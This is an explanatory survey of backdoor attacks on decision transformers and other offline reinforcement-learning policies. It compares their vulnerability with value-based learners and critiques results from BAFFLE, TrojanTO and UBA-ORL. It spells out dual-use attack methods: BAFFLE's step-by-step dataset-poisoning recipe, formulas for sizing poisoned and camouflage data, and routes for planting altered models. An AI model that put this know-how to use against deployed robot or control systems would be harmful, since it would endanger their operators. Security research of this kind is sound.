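# Backdoor attacks on decision transformers and other return-conditioned sequence policies

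## How return-conditioned sequence policies work and what a backdoor in one is

A decision transformer (DT) is a neural network that learns to control a robot or play a game by predicting the next action in recorded trajectories. It is the best-known sequence policy, a type of policy that chooses each action based on recent states, actions and returns-to-go. The return-to-go (RTG) is the sum of rewards from the present step to the end of the episode. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a policy. The policy works normally until a chosen input pattern, the trigger, appears, and then it acts as the attacker wants. Researchers have planted backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents since at least 2019, mostly in agents that learn by estimating how much reward an action will eventually bring. Sequence policies don't make these estimates, but it is not obvious whether that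 makes them easier or harder to backdoor, and a lot depends on how they are trained and run.

### Learning from recordings

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions, to collect as much reward as possible. The policy usually learns by trial and error. Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this takes time on real robots, wears out hardware and raises safety problems. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and never acts in the environment during training. The recordings can come from human operators, hand-written controllers or partly trained policies.

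Suppose a small hopping robot reports two numbers, its height and its forward speed, has one motor, and earns reward for moving forward. A five-step recording might look like this:

| Timestep | State (height, speed) | Action (torque) | Reward | RTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20, 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 1.05, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.30, 0.9 | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.15, 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 4 |
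| 5 | 1.35, 1.2 | −0.1 | 3 | 3 |

The last column is calculated afterwards by adding up the recorded rewards backwards from the end: 3 at step 5, then 1 + 3 = 4, 2 + 4 = 6, 0 + 6 = 6 and 1 + 6 = 7. Going down the column, each RTG equals the previous one minus the reward just received, or R(t+1) = R(t) − r(t). Filling in the column requires the whole recording, because the 7 at step 1 includes the 3 that the robot earns at step 5.

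### The decision transformer, step by step

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed treating such a recording as a sentence and training a GPT-style architecture on it. They used RTGs instead of raw rewards so that the action would depend on the reward still wanted, which past rewards don't specify. The sentence for the robot above is R1, s1, a1, R2, s2, a2 and so on, with three tokens per timestep.

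Each token starts as a number or list of numbers. A separate linear layer for each token type (RTG, state, action) turns it into a fixed-length vector, and the model adds a learned timestep vector, which is the same for all three tokens of a step. The network receives only the last K timesteps, its context window. K was 20 in the robot locomotion experiments, which gives 59 tokens rather than 60 when the model chooses an action, because that action does not exist yet.

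The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention. From each token i the layer computes a query q(i), a key k(i) and a value v(i), and its output at position i is a weighted sum:

z(i) = Σ over j ≤ i of w(i,j) · v(j), where the weights w(i,j) are the softmax of the products ⟨q(i), k(j)⟩.

The restriction j ≤ i is the causal mask, which prevents later tokens from affecting earlier predictions. Every earlier token in the window can still directly affect the current action, including a state from 19 steps ago.

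The model reads its predicted action off the position of the current state. For step 3 in the table it gets eight tokens (7, s1, a1, 6, s2, a2, 6, s3) and the right answer is 0.2. For continuous actions the training loss is the squared error, averaged over the window:

L = (1/K) Σ (predicted a(t) − recorded a(t))²

A prediction of 0.5 at step 3 would contribute a squared error of 0.09. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, cross-entropy replaces squared error. The loss has no term for reward, so the model is trained to reproduce each recorded action whether it turned out well or badly. Only the RTG in the input tells the model which actions turned out better. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and RTGs, but saw no improvement.

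At deployment nobody knows the future rewards, so the user makes up the first RTG. This is the target return. The loop then goes:

1. The policy receives the target return and the first state, and outputs an action.
2. The environment returns a reward and a new state.
3. The software subtracts the reward from the RTG, by the same R(t+1) = R(t) − r(t), and appends the action, the new RTG and the new state to the sequence.
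4. It drops anything older than K timesteps and asks for the next action.

Suppose the user asks the hopping robot for a return of 10 and it earns the same rewards as in the table. The RTG tokens will read 10, 9, 9, 7, 6, and the episode will end 3 short of the target. In training, each token gives the return the recorded episode went on to earn, but at deployment it gives the return still requested, which the policy may well fail to reach. Chen and colleagues asked for 3,600 on Hopper and 5,000 on Walker, about what an expert policy earns, and for 6,000 on HalfCheetah, about half the expert level. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes a more aggressive practice of setting the first RTG above the theoretical maximum.

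The target return steers the policy's behavior. When Chen and colleagues varied it widely, the return the policy earned followed it on every task, almost exactly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes an ideal DT as a family of policies indexed by target return. The history matters too, at least in Atari games. Cutting the window to a single timestep lowered the score from 106 to 2.5 on Pong and from 268 to 74 on Breakout, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. The old RTGs are probably the least useful part of that history. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that, in theory, only the latest RTG affects the action, and they got better performance by removing the rest.

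Two other kinds of offline learner serve as comparisons. A value-based learner estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward after taking action a in state s, and prefers actions with high estimates. It trains each estimate to match the immediate reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next step, so a reward late in a trajectory gradually raises the values of the actions that led to it. Estimates for actions missing from the dataset can be very wrong. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, summarize the usual fixes. CQL lowers those estimates, while IQL avoids querying them.

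Behavior cloning (BC), a simpler alternative, copies the recorded actions using the same kind of supervised loss as a DT. It has no RTG input and no value estimates, so it imitates good and bad trajectories alike.

Chen and colleagues report average scores of 74.7 for the DT, 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for BC on nine locomotion datasets, where 100 is expert level. Part of the DT's lead over BC comes from distinguishing good recordings from bad ones. When they trained BC on only the best tenth of the data, it averaged 56.7 on the medium and medium-replay datasets, compared with 56.1 for the DT.

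Later attacks also target two DT variants. The Graph Decision Transformer (GDT), from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2023), arranges the tokens as a graph whose edges mark which token directly influences which, and otherwise trains and runs like a DT. The Decision ConvFormer (DC), from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), replaces attention with short convolution filters, one each for RTGs, states and actions. In each layer, these filters cover only the current and previous timesteps.

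### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor has two aims, and an attack that meets only one of them has failed. *TrojanWorld* (2026) defines it as a compromise of training after which the model keeps its normal behavior on benign inputs but follows the attacker's chosen response when the trigger is present. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, the study with most of the direct experiments on sequence policies, write both aims as one quantity for the attacker to minimize. With π for the clean policy, π′ for the backdoored one, δ for the trigger and a† for the target action, it is, summed over states:

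‖π′(history, s + δ) − a†‖ + λ ‖π′(history, s) − π(history, s)‖

The first term is the distance between the triggered action and the target action. The second is the distance between the two policies when there is no trigger. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about going unnoticed. The trigger changes only the newest state in the window. In these tasks a state is a list of sensor-like numbers, so a trigger is a particular change to a few of them. For the toy robot, it could be a height reading of 1.48 when the robot is actually much lower.

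An action-level backdoor forces one specified action, while a policy-level backdoor aims at an outcome, such as a low return, and leaves the individual actions open. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *UNIDOOR* with a self-driving car. An action-level trigger makes the car turn sharply, while a policy-level trigger sends it to the hospital instead of the school by whatever route. They consider action-level backdoors more dangerous because an attacker can string triggers together into new plans without any retraining. Action-level backdoors do seem more flexible, but a forced action may do no harm. For example, a hopping robot that applies the wrong torque for one step may recover. A policy-level backdoor meant to lower the return succeeds only if the return falls.

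### Where the attacker gets in

An attacker can act before, during or after training, and each point of entry calls for different powers.

The attacker poisons the data before training. *BAFFLE* (2022) was the first attack to hide a backdoor in an offline dataset this way. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a fairly demanding version of the scenario, in which the attacker is an ordinary contributor who can submit trajectories and request deletions but has no access to the victim's algorithm, settings or weights. The backdoor stays mostly dormant until the attacker asks for some of the contributed data to be deleted. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker with more access to the data, who can read the entire dataset and rewrite the states, actions and rewards of up to 5% of its transitions, but cannot access the training process. Both attackers have to guess how an unknown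 learner will respond to the poisoned data.

An attacker with access during training can adjust the attack as the agent learns. In *UNIDOOR*, the attacker reads and edits the replay buffer, the store of experience from which an online agent learns, and tunes the poisoned rewards according to how well the agent is learning both the normal task and the backdoor. An offline learner has no buffer that fills with new experience, so the nearest equivalent would be an attacker with access to the training job.

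In *TrojanTO*, the attacker edits the model after training. This requires write access to the weights and a handful of trajectories from the same task, but not the original dataset or any role in the original training run. Dai and colleagues describe two plausible routes: someone fine-tunes a public model and uploads the altered copy to a site such as Hugging Face, or an employee with legitimate access alters a model inside a company. They argue that attacks after training will matter more as models grow and fewer users can afford to train their own. This argument is weaker for the small networks in their experiments, since a three-layer DT takes little compute to train from scratch.

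After planting a backdoor, an attacker still has to get the trigger to the policy. *TrojanTO*, *UNIDOOR* and *UBA-ORL* all assume that the attacker can alter the policy's observations at deployment. This is a large assumption, because someone who can write false values into a robot's sensor stream can already make a clean policy misbehave. The backdoor adds predictability, since the attacker knows in advance which reading produces which action and can leave the sensors alone the rest of the time. A physical trigger, such as a sticker in front of a camera, would need less access, but Dai and colleagues tested no image-based tasks and list them as future work. In their attack, the user still sets the target return, so the attacker alters the state tokens but not the RTG tokens.

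### The test tasks

Nearly all the experiments run in simulation on D4RL, a benchmark collection from Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) that pairs each recorded dataset with a simulator for testing the trained policy. *TrojanTO* uses six tasks. The last column gives the average return of a clean DT.

| Task | What the policy controls | Numbers per state | Numbers per action | Recorded trajectories | Clean DT return |
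|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Simulated locomotion | 11 | 3 | 3,213 | 3,081 |
| HalfCheetah | Simulated locomotion | 17 | 6 | 1,000 | 4,994 |
| Walker2d | Simulated locomotion | 17 | 6 | 1,190 | 3,366 |
| AntMaze | Four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze | 27 | 8 | 10,153 | 0.58 |
| Kitchen | Robot arm with a microwave, kettle and so on | 59 | 9 | 600 | 1.39 |
| Pen | Robot hand turning a pen | 45 | 24 | 3,754 | 1,908 |

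The datasets differ in quality. HalfCheetah and Walker2d use "medium" data, generated by a policy whose training was stopped early. Hopper uses equal parts medium and expert data. Pen uses "cloned" data, half from human demonstrations and half from a policy that imitates them. AntMaze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The clean DT reaches the goal in somewhat more than half of its attempts.

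### Scoring an attack

Dai and colleagues score each attack with three numbers. One of them, the attack success rate (ASR), measures how often the trigger produces the attacker's target action. They run 100 episodes, insert the trigger at a single step in each, and count an episode as a success if every component of the resulting action falls within a fixed tolerance of the target action. This criterion is much harder to meet on tasks whose actions have many components. If each component independently landed within tolerance 95% of the time, the attack would succeed in 86% of episodes on Hopper, where actions have three components, and in 29% on Pen, where they have 24.

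Benign task performance (BTP) covers the disguise. It is the backdoored policy's return without the trigger, divided by the clean policy's return and clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The combined score (CP) is the harmonic mean of the two:

CP = 2 × ASR × BTP / (ASR + BTP)

Suppose a backdoored DT on Hopper hits the target action in 60 of 100 episodes and averages a return of 2,619 without the trigger. ASR is then 0.60, and BTP is 2,619 / 3,081 = 0.85. CP is 2 × 0.60 × 0.85 / 1.45 = 0.70, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.725, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower score. CP is zero if either score is zero.

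Dai and colleagues compute CP for each training run and then average the results, so the published averages can look like arithmetic errors. For example, if two runs both have a BTP of 0.8, but one has an ASR of 1 and the other an ASR of 0, their CPs are 0.89 and 0, which average to 0.44. Plugging the mean ASR of 0.5 into the formula instead gives 0.62. A reported CP well below what the reported ASR and BTP imply suggests that the attack works in some runs and fails in others.

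BTP is also noisy on tasks where performance varies a lot between episodes. In AntMaze, a success rate of 0.58 over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 0.05, so a BTP of 0.9 in a single run could easily be due to chance.

Studies of policy-level backdoors mostly use another measure, the performance drop, which is the return lost under the trigger as a percentage of the return without it. A policy that earns 3,081 normally and 1,500 under the trigger has a drop of 51%. Wang and colleagues use this measure in *UBA-ORL*, arguing that offline reinforcement learning has no equivalent of a successful classification. The two measures can disagree completely. A backdoor that forces the target action every time, for one harmless step, has an ASR of 1 and a drop near zero. A strange sensor reading that just destabilizes the robot until it falls over has a large drop but may have an ASR of 0.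 The same reading might also make a clean policy fall over, which the performance drop does not check.

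## What the training objectives predict about vulnerability

An attacker can poison the training data with a recording that pairs a triggered state with the target action. A value-based learner uses this recording to estimate the action's value, whereas a sequence policy learns to copy the action. This suggests that decision transformers should be easier to poison than value-based learners. Much of that argument holds, but it depends on which parts of the data the attacker can edit and how unusual the trigger is.

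### Value-based learners: making a bad action look good

To poison a value-based learner, the attacker has to make the target action look valuable in triggered states, and the obvious way is to raise its reward. Suppose the toy robot is in a state where carrying on normally earns 1 now and a discounted 49 later, for a total of 50. The attacker adds the trigger to the state, swaps in the target action and raises the reward to 3, but leaves the recorded next state unchanged. The learner therefore trains its estimate for the target action towards 3 + 49 = 52. The action might actually make the robot fall over and earn almost nothing afterwards, but an offline learner never tries it, so it gets no data to correct the estimate.

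A margin of 2 is thin because the 49 is an estimate that changes during training, and an error of a few points could erase the attacker's advantage. Zhao and colleagues argue that an inflated reward dominates the Bellman update, but that claim seems too strong for a single step of a long task. Inflating the rewards throughout a triggered episode works better because the increases add up. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 1 per step adds nearly 100 to the discounted return over a long episode.

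The next obstacle is CQL's penalty on unfamiliar actions, which can keep the value of those actions low even if the attacker has given them high rewards. Zhao and colleagues call this a "conservatism barrier". They get around it by moving the recorded action a few small steps towards lower value, so that the harmful action stays close to familiar ones.

However, CQL's penalty may hinder the attacker less than this suggests. It lowers values across all actions but also raises the value of the action recorded in the data for each state. In a triggered state, that is the attacker's target action, so the penalty should favor it if the network can distinguish triggered states from clean ones. The penalty works against the attacker mainly when the network treats a triggered state as a clean one, where the target action is uncommon in the data.

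The attacker may not need to inflate rewards either. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) insert the trigger into past observations and replace high-return actions with the target action. Their attack reached a 100% success rate in several environments while keeping rewards within each environment's normal limits. They attacked online agents, but the toy example shows why something similar could work offline. If the attacker leaves the reward at 1, the target action gets credit for what the good action achieved, so its training target is 1 + 49 = 50, the same as the good action's.

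### Sequence policies: changing the label

A decision transformer learns to predict recorded actions directly, without using a value estimate, so an attacker who replaces a recorded action of −0.5 with 1 changes the training label. How much this changes the prediction depends on how many other training examples have inputs that the network does not distinguish from the altered example's input.

Take one component of the action and a group of input windows that the network cannot tell apart. Suppose a share p of them has the target action a† as its label, and the rest have the clean action a. If the network outputs y for the whole group, its average squared error is

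L(y) = p (y − a†)² + (1 − p)(y − a)²

The derivative is 2p(y − a†) + 2(1 − p)(y − a). Setting it to zero gives

y = p a† + (1 − p) a

This is the minimum because the second derivative is 2, which is positive. If the clean actions vary, a is their average. When every window in the group contains the trigger and the attacker's label, p = 1 and the best prediction is the target action.

If the clean action is −0.5, the target is 1 and p = 0.1, the best prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35. The attack moves the action by 0.15 and leaves it 1.35 short of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. With an illustrative tolerance of 0.05, meeting the success criterion of Dai and colleagues would require p to be at least 1 − 0.05/1.5, or about 0.967.

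| Share poisoned (p) | Best prediction | Distance from target | Within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.35 | 1.35 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.97 | 0.955 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Yes |

Discrete actions make the attack easier. With cross-entropy, the best prediction gives the target action a probability of p, its share of the training examples in the group. If the group has only two labels and the policy picks the more likely one, the attack succeeds completely once p passes 0.5. Squared error has no such threshold, because its best prediction is the average of the actions in the group, which may be an action that appears nowhere in the data.

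### How unusual the trigger has to be

The share p is not the share of the dataset that the attacker poisons. An attacker who alters 1% of the data can still have p = 1 if the trigger never occurs naturally, and one who alters 10% can have a low p if the trigger looks like an ordinary reading. Let ρ be the poisoned share of the whole dataset, b(x) the density of input x in the poisoned data and c(x) its density in the clean data. Then

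p(x) = ρ b(x) / (ρ b(x) + (1 − ρ) c(x))

Suppose the attacker poisons 5% of the data, and the triggered reading is 100 times as common in the poisoned data as in the clean data. Then p = 5 / 5.95 = 0.84, and the prediction in the example rises from −0.5 to 0.76, still 0.24 short of the target. For the prediction to come within 0.05 of the target, the reading would have to be about 550 times as common in the poisoned data as in the clean data.

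Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyze this mixture for classification. They conclude that a trigger of a given size works best in the direction where the clean data vary least. For Gaussian data, the trigger size needed grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of training examples. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small trigger is enough. Robot states may well have such directions, because physics links the readings. For example, a height and a joint angle can each be normal even though the two never occur together.

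They also found that stronger triggers work better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, raising the pixel value of a square patch from 15 to 30 (out of 255) increased backdoor accuracy from 87% to 99%. But Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, show that strengthening the trigger only in training can make the attack less successful. For linear classifiers trained with squared error, they proved that if the trigger's strength at deployment is fixed, success peaks at some training strength and then declines. An image network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the data poisoned, showed the same pattern.

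A linear model illustrates the reason. Suppose the trigger has to shift the output by 1.5. If the trigger has size 1 in training, the model needs a weight of 1.5 on that input. If it has size 3, a weight of 0.5 is enough. At deployment, a trigger of size 1 then shifts the output by 1.5 in the first model but by only 0.5 in the second. This could matter for a robot if the attacker can write any number into the dataset but can only change the real sensor's reading slightly. It is not a problem for an attacker who uses the same trigger in both places. Both theories concern classifiers, so they suggest what a decision transformer might do but do not prove it.

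Training also does not always find the best possible prediction. If 1% of the steps are poisoned, a network that ignores the trigger and always outputs −0.5 incurs an average penalty of just 0.01 × 1.5² = 0.0225. This may be small compared with the error it makes anyway on noisy recordings, so training could be slow to pick up the trigger even when p = 1. Dai and colleagues argue that a single loss over clean and poisoned data gives an "ambiguous learning signal", and their attack gives the poisoned step a separate loss term. The labels conflict only where the network cannot tell the inputs apart, but a separate term does let the attacker give a rare example more weight, which someone who can only edit the data cannot do directly.

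### The fixed-label argument

*UBA-ORL*, the attack that stays mostly dormant until the victim deletes some of the data, gives the clearest account of how value-based learning differs. Image classifiers already had attacks of this kind, but Wang and colleagues give two reasons why those methods do not carry over to offline reinforcement learning. First, an attacker can flip an image's label, whereas offline reinforcement learning trains on the mismatch between successive value estimates and has "no fixed label to flip". Second, the training targets drift, because each one depends on a network that is still changing. In the toy example, the estimate of future reward might be 10 early in training and 49 later, so the target for the same recorded step would rise from 11 to 50. This makes it hard to design camouflage for a particular example in advance.

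The argument concerns value estimates and applies less well to the policies that learners build from them. Wang and colleagues attacked TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL. TD3+BC includes a behavior cloning term in the policy's loss, the squared distance to the recorded action. IQL also trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that seem better than average. BCQ restricts its choices to actions resembling the recorded ones. All three therefore use the recorded action as something like a label, although value estimates affect how much it counts. CQL fits the argument better, but they did not attack it.

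Chen and colleagues train the decision transformer on a label that stays fixed from the first update to the last. The argument in *UBA-ORL* therefore does not apply to all offline learning, and for sequence policies it supports the opposite conclusion.

Wang and colleagues did not attack decision transformers, so the following inference is untested. Their method plants two kinds of episode with the same trigger and the same inflated reward. Backdoor episodes contain harmful actions, and camouflage episodes keep the original ones. In one Hopper experiment, these made up 2.5% and 7.5% of the data, so the backdoor share of triggered episodes, p, was 0.25. If a decision transformer can tell triggered inputs from clean ones but cannot tell the two kinds of episode apart, it should output the weighted average of their actions. For a harmful action of 1 and an original action of −0.5, that is −0.125.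 If the victim deletes the camouflage episodes and retrains, p and the output should both become 1.

An attacker could use this formula to choose the amount of camouflage in advance, which is much harder with drifting targets. The camouflage would be imperfect, because the action would already be 0.375 away from normal before the deletion. Halving that gap would take seven camouflage episodes for every backdoor episode. The formula could also fail because Wang and colleagues draw the two kinds of episode from different recordings, so a flexible network might use the rest of the state to tell the two kinds apart instead of averaging.

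### Why sequence policies might be easier to backdoor

Decision transformers may be easier to poison than methods that learn value estimates because their training labels are fixed. An attacker who can edit actions sets the labels directly and does not need to predict how value estimates will develop. This seems right, but it also applies to behavior cloning, which has the same labels and nearly the same loss. If fixed labels are what matters, behavior cloning should be about as easy to poison. If a decision transformer turned out much easier or harder to poison than behavior cloning on the same data, the difference would have to come from the RTG or the history.

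The advantage also applies only to data poisoning, because an attacker who edits a trained model can choose a new loss. TD3+BC and IQL both produce a policy network that maps states to actions, and the attacker could fine-tune it on triggered states with squared error, as with a decision transformer. The original training objective therefore gives little reason to expect sequence policies to be easier targets after training.

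A decision transformer also lacks value estimates that could expose a bad action and a penalty on unfamiliar actions. These features probably protect value-based learners less than they appear to. Value-based learners don't check an action's real consequences either. They rely on the recorded reward and next state, which can make a harmful action look good. The penalty may even help the attacker when the trigger is distinctive. The RTG also gives a decision transformer weak protection, because the model might associate the target action only with the returns at which that action appeared in training.

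The wide context gives the attacker more places to put a trigger. A window of 20 Hopper states holds 220 numbers, compared with 11 for a single state, and a pattern spread over several steps could be very rare in clean data, which should push p towards 1. But a wide context also creates more ways for the input at deployment to differ from the input in training, so the right context is harder to reproduce. Dai and colleagues point out that if the attacker adds the trigger to every state in a training window, the network learns from windows full of triggers. At deployment it may instead receive 19 clean states and one triggered one.

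### Why they might be harder

Dai and colleagues stress that sequence policies do not try to maximize reward, so attacks that rely on inflated rewards lose their main way of influencing the policy. This is an obstacle for an attacker who can edit only rewards. Against a value-based learner, such an attacker could raise the reward wherever a suitable state and action already occur together. In a decision transformer, the same edit changes only the RTG inputs, not the action labels. But an attacker who can edit actions has little need to inflate rewards. Value-based attacks use rewards to change which action the policy prefers, and in a decision transformer, editing the action label does that directly.

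Dai and colleagues also suggest that the large size of sequence policies makes existing attacks less effective, but theory gives some reason to expect the opposite. Wang, Kundu and colleagues cite work by Manoj and Blum (2021) showing that linear models with more parameters than they need have more capacity to memorize backdoor data and are more susceptible to attack. A larger network likewise has more capacity to learn the backdoor alongside the normal behavior.

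The history is a more serious obstacle because a trigger in the newest state changes only one of the 59 tokens in a 20-step window, and the other 58 still indicate the normal action. Robot movements are fairly smooth, so past states and actions may predict the next action well enough that the network relies little on the current state.

Attention can give tokens different weights. If all 59 tokens had the same attention score, the triggered token would get 1/59 of the weight, or 1.7%. If its score were 5 higher than each of the others, it would get 72%, and at 8 higher it would get 98%. Training can produce such differences. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also carry the current state to the prediction even if attention gives it little weight. The history can outweigh the trigger, but the architecture does not guarantee this. Whether it does probably depends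 on how many poisoned examples the network receives and how much the attacker can emphasize them.

The last difficulty for the attacker is making the policy output an exact continuous action. This is also hard with value-based learners, since their policies control the same robots with the same number of motors. Squared error may still make sequence policies harder to attack when the trigger is only partly distinctive. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value would switch completely to the target action once it scored 52 against 50 for the alternative, whereas a decision transformer moves only part of the way toward it. The difference is smaller in practice because TD3+BC trains a smooth policy network with a loss that includes a squared-error term, so it can also settle on an action between the two.

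Some of this difficulty comes from the scoring. In the earlier example with 5% of the data poisoned, the decision transformer outputs 0.76 when the attacker wants 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, the attack counts as a complete failure, even though a robot that applies a torque of 0.76 instead of −0.5 may well fall over.

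## Poisoning the training data: value-based learners and sequence policies compared

The choice of score also makes a big difference in the poisoning experiments. Most of the evidence comes from one attack, BAFFLE. Its developers measured how much return a poisoned policy lost when the trigger appeared, and found large losses across nine offline learning algorithms, none of them a decision transformer. Dai and colleagues later ran a version of BAFFLE on three sequence policies, counted how often it produced an exact action, and found that it usually failed. Because they changed both the attack and the score, the comparison doesn't show that sequence policies are harder to poison.

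### How BAFFLE poisons a dataset

The attacker in *BAFFLE* needs only the dataset and never touches the environment or the victim's training. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker trains a deliberately bad policy by running an ordinary offline algorithm on the clean data with the goal reversed, so that it minimizes return.
2. The attacker picks 10% of the recorded steps at random and asks the bad policy what it would do in each of those states.
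3. In each chosen state, the attacker writes in the trigger by setting three velocity readings to their median values in the dataset.
4. The attacker replaces the recorded action with the bad policy's action and sets the reward to the 75th percentile of all rewards in the dataset.
5. The altered steps go back into the dataset in place of the originals.

In the toy recording, step 2 has a height of 1.05, a speed of 0.1, a torque of 0.8 and a reward of 0. The median speed is 0.5 and the 75th percentile of the rewards is 2. If the bad policy outputs a torque of −1 and speed is the only trigger reading, the altered step keeps its height of 1.05 but has a speed of 0.5, a torque of −1 and a reward of 2.

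The attacker trains a policy to minimize return because harmful actions are hard to find in the data. A reasonably competent policy usually generated the data, so even the actions with the lowest rewards may not be very harmful. Minimizing return works well offline because the fixed dataset already covers states late in an episode. An online learner with the same goal would make the robot fall over immediately and never learn how to fail later. On Hopper, the worst policy had a return of 252, compared with 3,559 for the best clean policy.

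BAFFLE gives poisoned steps a fairly modest reward, at the 75th percentile, because many very high rewards would look suspicious. This reward was enough for the attack to work, probably in part because the harmful action also gets credit for the good next state in the recording. Against behavior cloning (BC), the attack works only through the trigger and the swapped action.

Poisoning 10% of the data reduced normal performance by only about 3.4% on average over four tasks. BEAR, one of the value-based learners, was an exception and lost about 35% on Hopper. Normal performance tended to get worse as the poisoning rate rose to 20%, 30% and 40%.

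### Return lost by each learner

BAFFLE's developers measured the lost return on a scale where the worst policy counts as zero:

drop = (return without trigger − return with trigger) / (return without trigger − worst policy's return)

The poisoned BC policy on Hopper scored 3,544 without the trigger and 805 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps, a drop of (3,544 − 805) / (3,544 − 252) = 83.2%. The table lists the published drops for five of the nine learners, plus the learner with the largest drop on each task. Carla-Lane is a simulated driving task with small images as states and a white patch in one corner as the trigger.

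| Task | BC | CQL | IQL | BCQ | TD3+BC | Worst hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.2% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 59.9% | 69.5% | BC, 83.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 37.5% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 40.0% | 37.5% | BEAR, 51.7% |
| Walker2d | 55.9% | 35.9% | 61.8% | 60.2% | 73.9% | AWAC, 82.8% |
| Carla-Lane | 15.7% | 23.0% | 6.1% | 16.8% | 14.6% | BEAR, 43.0% |

BC had the largest drop only on Hopper. On the other three tasks, the largest drop was in a learner that uses value estimates, and on Walker2d five learners lost more than BC. *BAFFLE* nevertheless describes BC as more vulnerable than the rest, which is hard to reconcile with its own averages for a trigger lasting 20 consecutive steps. In those averages, BC had the fifth-largest drop of the nine learners, at 59.9%, and CQL had the eighth-largest, at 49.5%.

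Two sets of percentages in the published table don't match the returns printed next to them. CQL's Hopper return falls from 3,075 without the trigger to 2,200 with it every 10 steps, a drop of 31.0% rather than the published 40.6%. The published percentages fit a normal return of about 3,530, so either the normal return or the percentages must be wrong. BEAR's drop on HalfCheetah is 34.1% rather than the published 51.7%. With that correction, BCQ has the largest drop on HalfCheetah, at 40.0%, and BC ties with TD3+BC for second. Neither correction gives BC the largest drop on a second task.

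These results slightly support the idea that fixed labels make a policy easier to poison. BC lost more than CQL on all three robot tasks, and CQL relies least on imitating recorded actions of the learners in the table. TD3+BC, which mixes the two approaches, averaged 48.9% over the four tasks, about the same as BC's 48.1%. But IQL also trains its policy by a kind of imitation, and it averaged only 35.9%, close to CQL's 33.0%.

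The results are also noisy. On Hopper, AWAC lost 27.7% with a trigger every 10 steps, 9.0% with one every 20 and 34.3% with one every 50, although fewer triggers shouldn't do more damage. The table averages 100 test episodes for each learner but gives no spread across training runs, so a gap of ten points between two algorithms may mean very little.

The drop also depends on how well the policy performs without the trigger. On Walker2d, the poisoned BC policy earned 835 without it, compared with 3,507 for CQL, so its return had much less room to fall. SAC-off, an offline version of an online algorithm, is an extreme case because it never learned to hop properly. It earned 496 on Hopper without the trigger and 509 with the trigger every 10 steps, so the lack of a drop doesn't show that it resists the attack.

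BAFFLE also tested whether the trigger alone caused the damage. Presenting it every 20 steps reduced clean policies' returns by an average of 3.3%, while poisoned policies lost 27.4%. Adding random noise to the trigger made almost no difference, which suggests that the poisoned policies had learned to react to a range of readings around the median values, not just the exact values.

### BAFFLE on sequence policies

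Dai and colleagues reran BAFFLE on the DT, the GDT and the DC, again poisoning 10% of the data. The original attack has no single target action, because the bad policy chooses a different action in each state, so they used fixed targets to calculate ASR. In the version they describe, the attacker picks 10% of the trajectories, adds the trigger to their states, replaces their actions with the target action and sets their rewards to 4.

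The results below are averages over six tasks, three target actions and three random seeds.

| Victim | ASR | BTP | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DT | 0.430 | 0.719 | 0.313 |
| GDT | 0.296 | 0.813 | 0.309 |
| DC | 0.381 | 0.844 | 0.405 |
| All three | 0.369 | 0.792 | 0.342 |

The attack produced the target action in a little over a third of episodes and reduced the normal return by about a fifth. Its success depended heavily on the target. When every component of the target action was 1, the maximum value, the published ASR averaged 0.862. For the other two targets, which mix different values, it was 0.112 and about 0.13.

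Dai and colleagues also raised the share of poisoned trajectories from 10% to 90%. These results appear to be for the DT with a target of all 1s, since the 10% figures match that case in their full results, apart from an apparent labeling error. Each cell gives ASR, then BTP.

| Poisoned trajectories | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.623 / 0.986 | 0.093 / 0.930 | 0.000 / 0.983 |
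| 30% | 0.907 / 0.955 | 0.203 / 0.938 | 0.017 / 0.970 |
| 50% | 0.960 / 0.972 | 0.227 / 0.945 | 0.030 / 0.933 |
| 70% | 0.967 / 0.890 | 0.300 / 0.925 | 0.267 / 0.542 |
| 90% | 1.000 / 0.848 | 0.177 / 0.892 | 1.000 / 0.064 |

On Hopper, raising the poisoning rate produced a working backdoor. On Walker2d, the attack success rate (ASR) reached 1 only at a 90% poisoning rate, when the policy had lost nearly all its normal ability. This barely counts as a backdoor, because anyone who tested the policy would notice that it could hardly walk.

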